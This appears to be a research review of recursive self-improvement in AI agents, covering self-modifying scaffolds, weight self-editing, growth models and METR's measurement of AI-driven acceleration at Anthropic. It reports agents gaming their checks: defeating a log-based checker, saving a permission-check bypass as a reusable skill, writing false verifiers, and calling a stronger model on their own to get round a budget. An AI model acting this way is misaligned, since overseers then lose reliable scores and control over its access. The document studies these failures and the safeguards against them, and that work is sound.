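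*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the code. Both belong to one program, the hyperagent, and the meta agent may rewrite any of it, including itself. The first meta agent's entire instruction was to modify any part of the code in a given folder.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and how many times it calls the model. It cannot change the model's weights, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds, the time limit for each round or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

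Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times and reported the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent in 80 rounds, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers then ran 100 rounds on two other tasks at once, which were predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot.

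| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent making every edit | 0.0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 59.0% | 0.348 |

During the run, the hyperagents only had to make the robot walk. In the final test, they had to write rewards that would make it raise its body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand tall and stay there, but the hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump.

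The first agent scored zero on paper decisions because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. If half the papers in the test had been accepted, guessing in the right format would score about 50 percent, and the gain in judgement would be closer to 20 points than to 70. Hyperagents seem to have replaced the work of adapting the instructions by hand, but the difference between their scores and those of the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task.

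In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite the rule for choosing parents. It started with random choice and soon wrote a version of a classic method that favours agents with high scores or few children. Average performance over the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with the hand-written rule, though these differences could be due to chance.

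### Whether skill at improvement transfers

A more direct test of recursion is to take a meta agent from one task and see how well it improves an agent for another. Zhang and colleagues did this with hyperagents from the experiments with papers and robots, and the new task was grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

One selection method favored meta agents whose descendants had improved quickly, whatever the agents' own scores. For each candidate, it took every descendant's gain over the candidate's score, multiplied that gain by 0.6 for each generation separating the two, and averaged the results. A gain of 10 points counted as 6 after one edit and 2.16 after three.

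During the test, the meta agent stayed fixed and had 50 rounds to produce task agents. Its score was the gain in test accuracy from the starting task agent to the best new one, selected using separate validation problems. Because the meta agent could not learn during the test, the result depends on the skill it already had.

| Parts taken from the earlier run | Median gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
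|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

All five meta agents transferred to the new task gained between 55 and 66 points, while agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing. This is good evidence that the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general.

Like human engineers, the transferred meta agents had learned to track scores across generations and store notes for later versions. One note recorded that generation 55 judged papers too harshly and generation 64 was more balanced. Another recorded that generation 66 accepted 94 percent of papers after an overcorrection. The next version added explicit reasons for rejection.

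The size of the gain is misleading, however, because the starting agents again scored about zero for failing to use the required format. A transferred meta agent that started from ProofAutoGrader, an existing, working grader, raised test accuracy only from 67.0 to 70.0 percent in 200 rounds. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred ones reached 64.0 percent and those starting from scratch reached 61.0 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. A better improver saved time at the start but did not lead to a clearly better final agent. In all these settings, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may have caused this, and they do not claim to have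 shown self-accelerating improvement.

### Choosing better parents and better evidence

Several other systems change only the scaffold but use their testing budget differently. The Self-Improving Coding Agent of 2025 edits its entire codebase, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the agent's score on a random part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17 to 53 percent. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always edits the best agent imitates this design, and its lower score suggests that the design abandons promising lines too early.

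The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, scores a potential parent by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 percent of its tasks, but A and its descendants together have solved only 40 of 100. Agent B solves 40 percent, but B and its descendants together have solved 60 of 100. The machine is more likely to choose B because it favors agents that lead to good successors. The combined score comes closer to measuring recursive self-improvement than an agent's own score does.

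The machine also has to divide a fixed budget between creating agents and testing them. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it creates a new agent only when N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an archive of 10 agents can grow after 100 tests, and an archive of 20 can grow after 400.

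Liu and colleagues keep this search method but give the editor more information. Earlier systems usually show it one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, any of them could have caused the failure. If a second task fails for the same reason and uses only two of those parts, the editor needs to check only those two. These comparisons use records the search has already produced, so they need no extra tests.

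This system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. The same scaffold reached 96.9 percent with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the changes were not specific to Qwen. The gain with Qwen is the largest on Polyglot among the systems described here, but we can't tell from a higher score alone whether the later agents were better editors. Testing that would require comparing them with a fixed editor.

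In a simulation, Liu and colleagues gave every method the same total budget, and each kind of edit used the same amount of it regardless of method. Their method came closer to a perfect scaffold whenever comparisons made a correct repair more likely. But the researchers set that advantage themselves, so the simulation cannot establish how large it is for real agents.

Other systems adapt during a task. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a software problem. This avoids a long search beforehand but leaves less time to test each change.

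### Who judges the changes

*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) observes that these systems rewrite different things but accept rewrites in much the same way. Either the model judges the change useful, or a single overall score goes up. Neither test shows which part of the agent caused a failure. AIDE², a system from 2026, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes cheating harder, but the removed markers show that secrecy is not enough if the agent produces the evidence.

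By contrast, the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators change along with the agents. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far it can scale. A changing evaluator could keep challenging the agents after a fixed set of tests has become too easy. But it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, and the agents and evaluators could drift together towards something people do not want. Detecting this drift would require a fixed outside measure.

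### Agents that edit model weights

Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine with the idea that an agent could eventually rewrite its own training script and train a new model. They left this for later because training takes a lot of computing power. Two papers from November 2026 describe an approach that needs less, in which a model edits its own weights directly, without training.

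Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, gave Qwen3.8-27B a programming session in which it could inspect its weights and internal activity. The model studied its own answers to mathematics problems, then wrote a program that calculated a change to the weights, for example from the difference in internal activity between right and wrong answers. The change had to be low-rank, meaning that a few rows and columns of numbers determine all of it. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the simplest such change takes 10,000 numbers to specify instead of 25 million.

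In each round, the system tested every candidate edit once on a hidden set of problems. It adopted the best edit that improved on the current model, and the edited model wrote the next edit. After five rounds, accuracy had risen from 73.95 to 76.45 percent on the hidden set and from 76.30 to 77.75 percent on problems not used in the process. The second gain, 1.45 points, is the better estimate of the improvement because the hidden set was used to select the edits.

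*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a larger gain of 6.6 points on unseen problems, also with a 27-billion-parameter model. In another experiment, a model repaired a damaged copy of itself without reading the original weights. The copy could solve almost nothing before the repair, which restored over 80 percent of the original accuracy on unseen image tasks.

These edits change the model itself and, unlike a longer workflow, don't increase the computation needed for each answer. The five successive gains in Zhang and Li's experiment also show that an edited model can go on making useful edits. Demonstrating recursion would also require showing that the edited model writes better edits than the original model would have written for the same weights. These edits are also harder to supervise, because a person can read the program that produced an edit but learn little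 from it about what else the new weights will make the model do.

### Compared with more attempts or a stronger model

An agent that rewrites its own code may improve simply by using more computing power. Zhang and colleagues found that the best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cost more to run than the first one, and that one of the improvements was making several attempts at each task. Their controls do not include the first agent with the same number of attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better tools. The hyperagent experiments have a similar gap, because they compare equal numbers of rounds even though an agent may make more model calls in each round. A run of 100 rounds on tasks involving papers and robots used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 33 million of them for self-modification.

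The effect of a stronger model is better documented, and it differs between the two programming benchmarks. On Polyglot, 80 rounds of self-modification raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The unmodified first agent scored 32.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evolved scaffold added only 1.3 points with that model and 1.2 with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered much more. The first agent scored 20.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19.0 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newer model did not help by itself. With the evolved scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5 percent. This is probably because SWE-bench tasks often require small changes to several large files, which is awkward for an agent that can only overwrite whole files. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current programming benchmarks, which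 could reduce the gains from this kind of self-modification.

Yin and colleagues found that their agent scored 90.6 percent on the mathematics test without restrictions, compared with 64.2 percent when it could use only GPT-3.5. The unrestricted agent did better mainly because it had begun, on its own, to call the more powerful GPT-4o. This would let a system get around a fixed budget, and it means that the higher score is not evidence of a better design.

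The Mendel Gödel Machine is the best evidence for changing the scaffold instead of the model. With its evolved scaffold, the small Qwen model beat the published Polyglot score of GPT-5, which Liu and colleagues estimate to be about 117 times larger. But a small model that makes many calls can use as much computing power as a large model that makes a few.

Zhang and Li's results allow a rough comparison between editing weights and taking more samples. Before any edits, the model answered 76.30 percent of the unseen problems correctly on average, but it solved 82.60 percent at least once in four attempts. Sampling four times could therefore add up to 6.3 percentage points, while five rounds of editing added 1.45. To gain the full 6.3 points, the system would need to run the model four times on every problem and reliably recognise the correct answer. The edits also raised the share solved at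 least once in four attempts to 84.80 percent, so the two methods can be combined.

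## How far a system can improve on fixed hardware

Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents made little further progress after a few hundred rounds. A system that could also redesign and retrain its own model might go much further on the same machine, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 made it 700 times faster to train a language model to the level of GPT-2. At that rate, software efficiency doubles about every nine months. But AI companies also hired more researchers and bought far more chips during those years, and a system on fixed hardware would not have the extra chips.

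### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the compiler

Yudkowsky debated this question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might go from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours. He based this partly on human evolution. Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, yet only humans have science. This suggests that modest changes to a mind can produce huge gains in ability.

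He compared improvements to the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Each atom that split caused an average of 1.0006 more to split, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. With an average just below 1, it would have died out. Similarly, if each improvement leads to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size, progress becomes self-sustaining.

Hanson thought of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, most of which give only a small advantage. Thousands of people and firms discover them and sell or copy them, so a project working alone should fall behind the rest of the world. He thought very fast growth was possible. The world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and he calculated that another jump of similar size would make it double in a week to a month. But he expected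 this growth to come from the whole economy rather than from a machine sealed off in a laboratory, which would have to make every discovery itself.

Past experience seemed to support Hanson, since programs that tried to improve themselves had always stopped making progress, much like Yampolskiy's self-optimising compiler. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the comparison too narrow, because a compiler has a fixed set of optimisations. He expected an AI that understood programming to keep finding new kinds. That is a fair reply, but such a system might still find them more and more slowly.

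### Whether each doubling comes sooner

Growth models make this question more precise. Cunningham and colleagues start with one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of the software and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the rate of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1, but four times as many if λ = 0.5, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, L^λ/A^β. If β = 1, the growth rate for the same number of researchers halves each time efficiency doubles.

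Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed machine. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the machine can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Improvement speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
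|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years |
| 0 | The same | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years |

With a difference of +0.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. No machine could achieve this, so at least one exponent would have to change before then. With a difference of −0.5, the system never stops improving, but it soon takes decades to make gains that once took a year.

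With a constant number of researchers, growth can speed up only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. For growth to speed up, AI labour would therefore have to grow quickly enough to offset this increasing difficulty.

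Whether better software amounts to more researchers is also uncertain. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model may not reduce the compute needed to run it. More copies of a model don't help with tasks it can't do. If a person has to spend one hour on every ten-hour project, infinitely fast AI can speed up the project at most tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models efficiency, which gives more AI research for the same compute, separately from capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A system without human help needs capability gains most, because nobody would do the tasks it can't.

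### Compute for experiments

Research also needs compute to test ideas, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works.

Suppose research output is the harmonic mean of labour L and compute K, which is 2/(1/L + 1/K). If both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much labour raises it to 1.82, and unlimited labour raises it only to 2, so any further gain requires more compute.

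Under other formulas, extra labour raises output more. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The harmonic mean has σ = 0.5, and any value below 1 limits how far extra labour can raise output on fixed compute. At σ = 1 there is no limit, but returns diminish. For example, if output is the square root of L × K, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the output. Above 1, enough labour can replace compute.

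Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when improvement speeds up on fixed hardware once AI can do all the researchers' work. In the notation used above, with γ as the weight of compute, the conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Improvement speeds up if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ is greater than β |
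| σ below 1 | β is negative |

With λ = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, each doubling takes 24 percent less time than the last if σ is above 1, at least once AI labour is plentiful. If σ equals 1, each doubling takes 7 percent more time than the last. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find, and then human researchers could also have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

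They then tried to measure σ from company spending, using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and labour can probably replace each other easily. This method gave σ = 2.58. When they instead counted experiments close in size to the company's largest models, they got −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

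The estimates disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the size of leading models grew even faster. If a calculation costs a tenth as much as before but a leading model needs a hundred times as many, an experiment on a leading model costs ten times as much. Companies shifted their spending towards compute during this period. That shift can be read as buying more of something that had become cheaper, if compute is priced per calculation, or as paying more for something they couldn't do without, if it is priced per experiment on a leading model.

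The data are not enough to show which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this share changed over time. The answer also depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the same compute can run a thousand times as many. A fixed reduction in test size doesn't remove the bottleneck, but an AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests might.

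Two analyses from November 2026 assume σ = 1, which lies between the two estimates. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives labour and experiment compute roughly equal weight. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45. Ten times as much labour multiplies progress by about 3.2 in the first analysis and 3.5 in the second, compared with 1.8 for the harmonic mean.

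### Theoretical ceilings

Some limits would remain even if compute for experiments were unlimited. In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy pointed to physical limits on computation and to problems that no program can solve quickly, or at all. He also noted that some tasks have a perfect solution. Programs have solved checkers, for example, so they cannot get any better at playing it.

Sorting a list is another task where software is already near its limit. Any method that works by comparing pairs needs at least 18.5 million comparisons to sort a million items in the worst case. Merge sort, a textbook method, needs about 19 million, so a self-improving system could save less than 3 percent of the comparisons. Many harder problems, such as finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities, probably have no fast method that is always exact, but a good approximate route is often enough. We can infer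 little from limits on individual problems about how much better a system could become at research as a whole.

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, a bound known as Landauer's limit. A machine that draws one kilowatt could therefore erase up to 3.5 × 10^23 bits a second, far more than current chips do. However, a system that can change only its software cannot approach this limit, because it has to use the chips it was given.

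The computer scientist Hector Zenil argued in 2026 that language models cannot improve indefinitely by training on their own output. When a model generates a finite set of examples, some rare patterns are missing by chance, and the next model cannot learn them. If each of 1,000 rare facts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any given example, a set of 1,000 examples will miss about 37 percent of them. Further rounds of training lose more, and without outside data the model's representation of what is true also drifts at random.

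This argument applies best to a model that learns to imitate its own unchecked samples. It is weaker if the system keeps its original data, or if something outside the model filters the results. A proof checker can run on the same fixed machine and reject every false proof, so the surviving examples contain information the model did not have. Zenil argues that imperfect checkers lead to a similar collapse. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a system can check answers, as in mathematics and code, and gets worse where it cannot. The argument therefore leaves room for large gains in subjects where answers can be checked, but less in subjects that depend on new observations of the world.

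A third limit comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate with unlimited time and memory. A finite number of internal revisions cannot raise a system's computability class. If each revision is itself a computation, one fixed program can simulate the original system, its rewrites and every successor, so it can compute anything the last successor can. In particular, no finite series of rewrites will produce a program that always determines whether other programs stop.

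The word "finite" is essential here. A system could guess that a program runs forever and change its answer if it sees the program stop. It needs at most one change to reach the correct answer, but until it makes that change, it can't tell whether it will need to. Endless revision can therefore reach correct answers that no ordinary program can give, although nobody could tell in general when to rely on them.

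This ceiling is very high. It doesn't limit speed, so a rewrite could make a program a billion times faster and still stay within it. Every known program, from a pocket calculator's to the best chess engine's, falls within it. A machine with fixed memory has a lower limit in principle, but that limit is also far out of reach. None of these ceilings is a reason to expect a system to stop improving at human level.

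### How an acceleration could start and end

Several researchers have also modelled self-improvement as a process in time. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when capability I could become infinite in a finite time. They show that it does if its rate of increase is always at least a × I^p, with a positive and p greater than 1. The time this takes is at most

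I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)),

where I₀ is the starting capability. With I₀ = 1, a = 0.1 a year and p = 1.5, the limit is 20 years. If capability grows no faster than this formula with p at most 1 and a bounded, it can still grow exponentially but never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the growth model above, p equals 1 + λ − β, so both models have the same threshold.

Jafari and colleagues argue that limits on power, memory and data transfer can keep growth below the threshold, and they propose power caps and throttling as controls. Their argument is useful for ruling out an infinite result, but a system can become dangerous long before that. Measuring p is also hard because its value depends on the scale used for capability. If an index grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so switching to the logarithm changes the measured p from 1 to 0 even though the system is the same.

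Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula that resembles Yudkowsky's comparison with the reactor. It defines a reproduction number

R = χa/h,

where a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and h is how much harder the gain makes further progress. (Burtsev writes σ for h.) Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 12 percent, but only half the benefit survives and further progress becomes 8 percent harder. R is then 6/8 = 0.75, and the effect fades over successive rounds. If faster review raised the surviving share to 80 percent, R would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

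In this model, extra compute speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of self-amplification, and a system can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. The time needed to build each successor also limits how fast the system improves. If R is 1.5 and a gain takes six months to improve the research, the effect of a small gain takes at least about ten months to double, even with unlimited compute.

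Burtsev also shows how acceleration can end on its own. Let capability x run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that the current approach can achieve, and let h = 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 6, R starts at 3, falls to 1.5 at x = 1/2 and drops below 1 once x passes 2/3. A system could therefore accelerate sharply for a while and then slow down on the same hardware. This doesn't establish a final ceiling, because a new approach would raise the limit.

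The model can also include Hanson's point about shared discoveries. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, with an R of 1.1. A machine isolated from the rest of the field loses this benefit.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of AI's effect on AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models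 free for the work.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

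METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration in AI development, perhaps 80 percent. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding back progress. However, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller on less well-defined work.

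Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore examine the trend in scores but must rely on METR's judgement about its cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning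 threshold.

Some critics read the scores differently. Commenting on METR's findings, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak to explain that. Anthropic's progress sped up once, about a year later, so it may have gained the same benefit late. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the data with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule that out. These scores are good evidence that progress became faster, but they do not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation of why.

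If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, roughly estimates that doubling the pace takes about ten times as much labour. The calculation assumes that better algorithms and extra training compute contributed equally to earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. With equal weights for labour and experiment compute, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra also allows for lower values, but reaches the final estimate of about ten after adding that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

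Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which agrees well with this. But in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the use of a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to its assumptions. With a harmonic mean, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve three times as fast unless compute for experiments also grew.

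A tenfold speed-up would still not show that the process can sustain itself. In September 2026, before METR's assessment appeared, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the process would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports from engineers suggested about 9 percent, though the figure seemed to be rising. According to dprkay, METR's trend is about 29 points a year. If the two indexes have the same scale and the whole tenfold gain came in one year, the gain works out to about 8 percent a point. The current figure could be higher if most of the gain came in the last few months.

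### A fixed machine and a company that buys chips

METR studied Anthropic while the company's hardware was growing, so the results cannot directly show what would happen on fixed hardware. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes them as moderate evidence that progress could accelerate with compute held constant. If extra labour were nearly useless without faster growth in compute, progress at Anthropic should not have doubled. But the results don't test the more moderate view that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may work only in larger models, so a system on fixed hardware might never discover them.

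METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that compute for experiments is a separate input. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more compute as well. In Greenblatt's formula, tripling progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only three times as much if compute also triples. Tadepalli calculates that with such an increase in compute, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. This calculation infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a record of what it did.

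In the growth model, buying more hardware can keep software progress from slowing. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency on fixed hardware takes 41 percent longer than the last. If the company doubles its hardware every year, the number of AI researchers grows because of both better software and more chips, and software efficiency can settle into doubling every year too. This progress depends on the purchases, though it looks self-sustaining from the outside. If the purchases stop, the next three doublings take about 14, 20 and 29 months.

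Buying chips can also create a feedback loop, because better AI brings in revenue that pays for more hardware. In the model by Jafari and colleagues, reinvestment produces runaway growth only if returns rise more than proportionally with the capital invested, and only above a certain amount of starting capital. A system on fixed hardware has no such loop unless it gets access to money or other computers.

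To separate the effects of software and hardware, outsiders would need to know how quickly a company's algorithms improve and how it divides its research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish these figures, along with the share of technical advances that AI produced.

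## Keeping safeguards in place over many rounds of change

A system improves over many rounds, and a safeguard has to work in the last round as well as the first. This is hard because a system that can revise its improvement procedure may also be able to revise whatever checks it. The gate is part of that procedure, and the records that an auditor reads and the routine that restores an earlier version may be too. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to either the records or the routine could undermine oversight.

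A safeguard can also fail without anyone editing it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. One uses the bypass once and saves nothing, while the other gets a high score for its task and saves the bypass as a reusable skill. Later versions of the second agent use the skill without knowing the situation it came from, and a model trained on their work may learn the same bypass.

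Inherited material can hurt performance too. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let language models write control programs for robots and carry a library of saved skills and notes from one task to the next. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9 percent of the time without a library, 60.6 percent with a library that another model had built, and 42.4 percent with its own library.

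### Protected rules and tests

Designers can keep the rules and tests for accepting changes where the system cannot modify them. This prevents the system from loosening them and letting further bad changes through. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two robot systems that work this way. In ENPIRE, people help build the safety, reset and verification services, which the coding agents can use but not modify. In RegenHarness, the part that revises the robot's workflow cannot weaken the rule for accepting revisions.

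A strict gate can slow learning. Luo and colleagues report on a simulated pushing task in which the most cautious gate accepted no updates, while a less cautious one accepted 31.6 percent when each stage had 2,000 trials. In separate runs, a robot that always adopted its updates learned better than it did with either gate. But in another study, an agent that accepted every revision of a robot's workflow made the robot worse within a few rounds. When the agent accepted only revisions that beat the current version, the success rate rose from 51 to 67 percent. A gate is therefore most useful when many proposals are bad.

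A protected rule can lose its effect even if its text never changes, because it may refer to something the system is allowed to change. Suppose a rule limits a robot arm's speed to 10, measured in centimetres per second. If an update switches the unit to metres per second, the same rule allows speeds a hundred times higher. Luo and colleagues suggest recording which version of each component a check covered, and treating the check as out of date when any of those components changes. This requires more testing, since one update can invalidate several checks.

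Tests also become less informative as a system improves. If a robot usually misses an object, designers only need to test whether it lifted the object. A better robot may lift the object every time but squeeze hard enough to damage it. Designers then have to update the protected test, and they might accidentally change the task. Luo and colleagues recommend keeping some examples fixed across versions, so that designers can tell whether an updated test measures the old task better or measures a new task.

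### A separate judge

Protecting a test does little good if the system wrote it. In one part of the SEAR experiments, agents practised in simulation without instructions or an outside judge, so they had to decide for themselves whether an attempt had succeeded. In one run, an agent saved a verifier, a program for checking success, which later passed 699 attempts and was wrong about 91 percent of them. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 percent in two similar runs without the verifier.

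Wang and colleagues could detect the poor result because a separate judge calculated the final scores. The judge tests the finished program from starting positions the agent has never seen and does not count the program's own reports of success. In another benchmark that Luo and colleagues review, coding agents' scores fell by 19 to 41 points out of 100 when hidden tests changed the conditions.

A separate judge needs its own data and sometimes its own sensors, because it can share a blind spot with the proposer if, for example, both rely on the same camera. The checker that one Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated was a separate program, but it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. In a simulated study described by Luo and colleagues, a robot's new skills passed their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. Its perception system could not represent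 a spatial relation the task required, and the agent had begun to optimise for the evaluator's errors.

### Safety conditions chosen in advance

Researchers who choose a safety standard after seeing the results may choose one that the system happens to meet. Yang and Xu avoided this in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a study of a simulated robot arm. A language model with fixed weights controlled the arm. The system could rewrite only the model's rules and facts about the robot, and the method for writing them. An attempt was unsafe if any part of the arm or gripper touched the table.

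In one experiment, the system rewrote its method for making agents, and Yang and Xu compared the new method with the old. They decided beforehand to call the result verified and safe recursive improvement only if agents made with the new method did better on unfamiliar tasks and had no more unsafe attempts. Each method produced agents in three fresh runs. The new agents succeeded in 443 of 594 attempts and the old ones in 304. However, the new agents touched the table twice, which counted as unsafe, and the old ones never did, so Yang and Xu did not make the claim.

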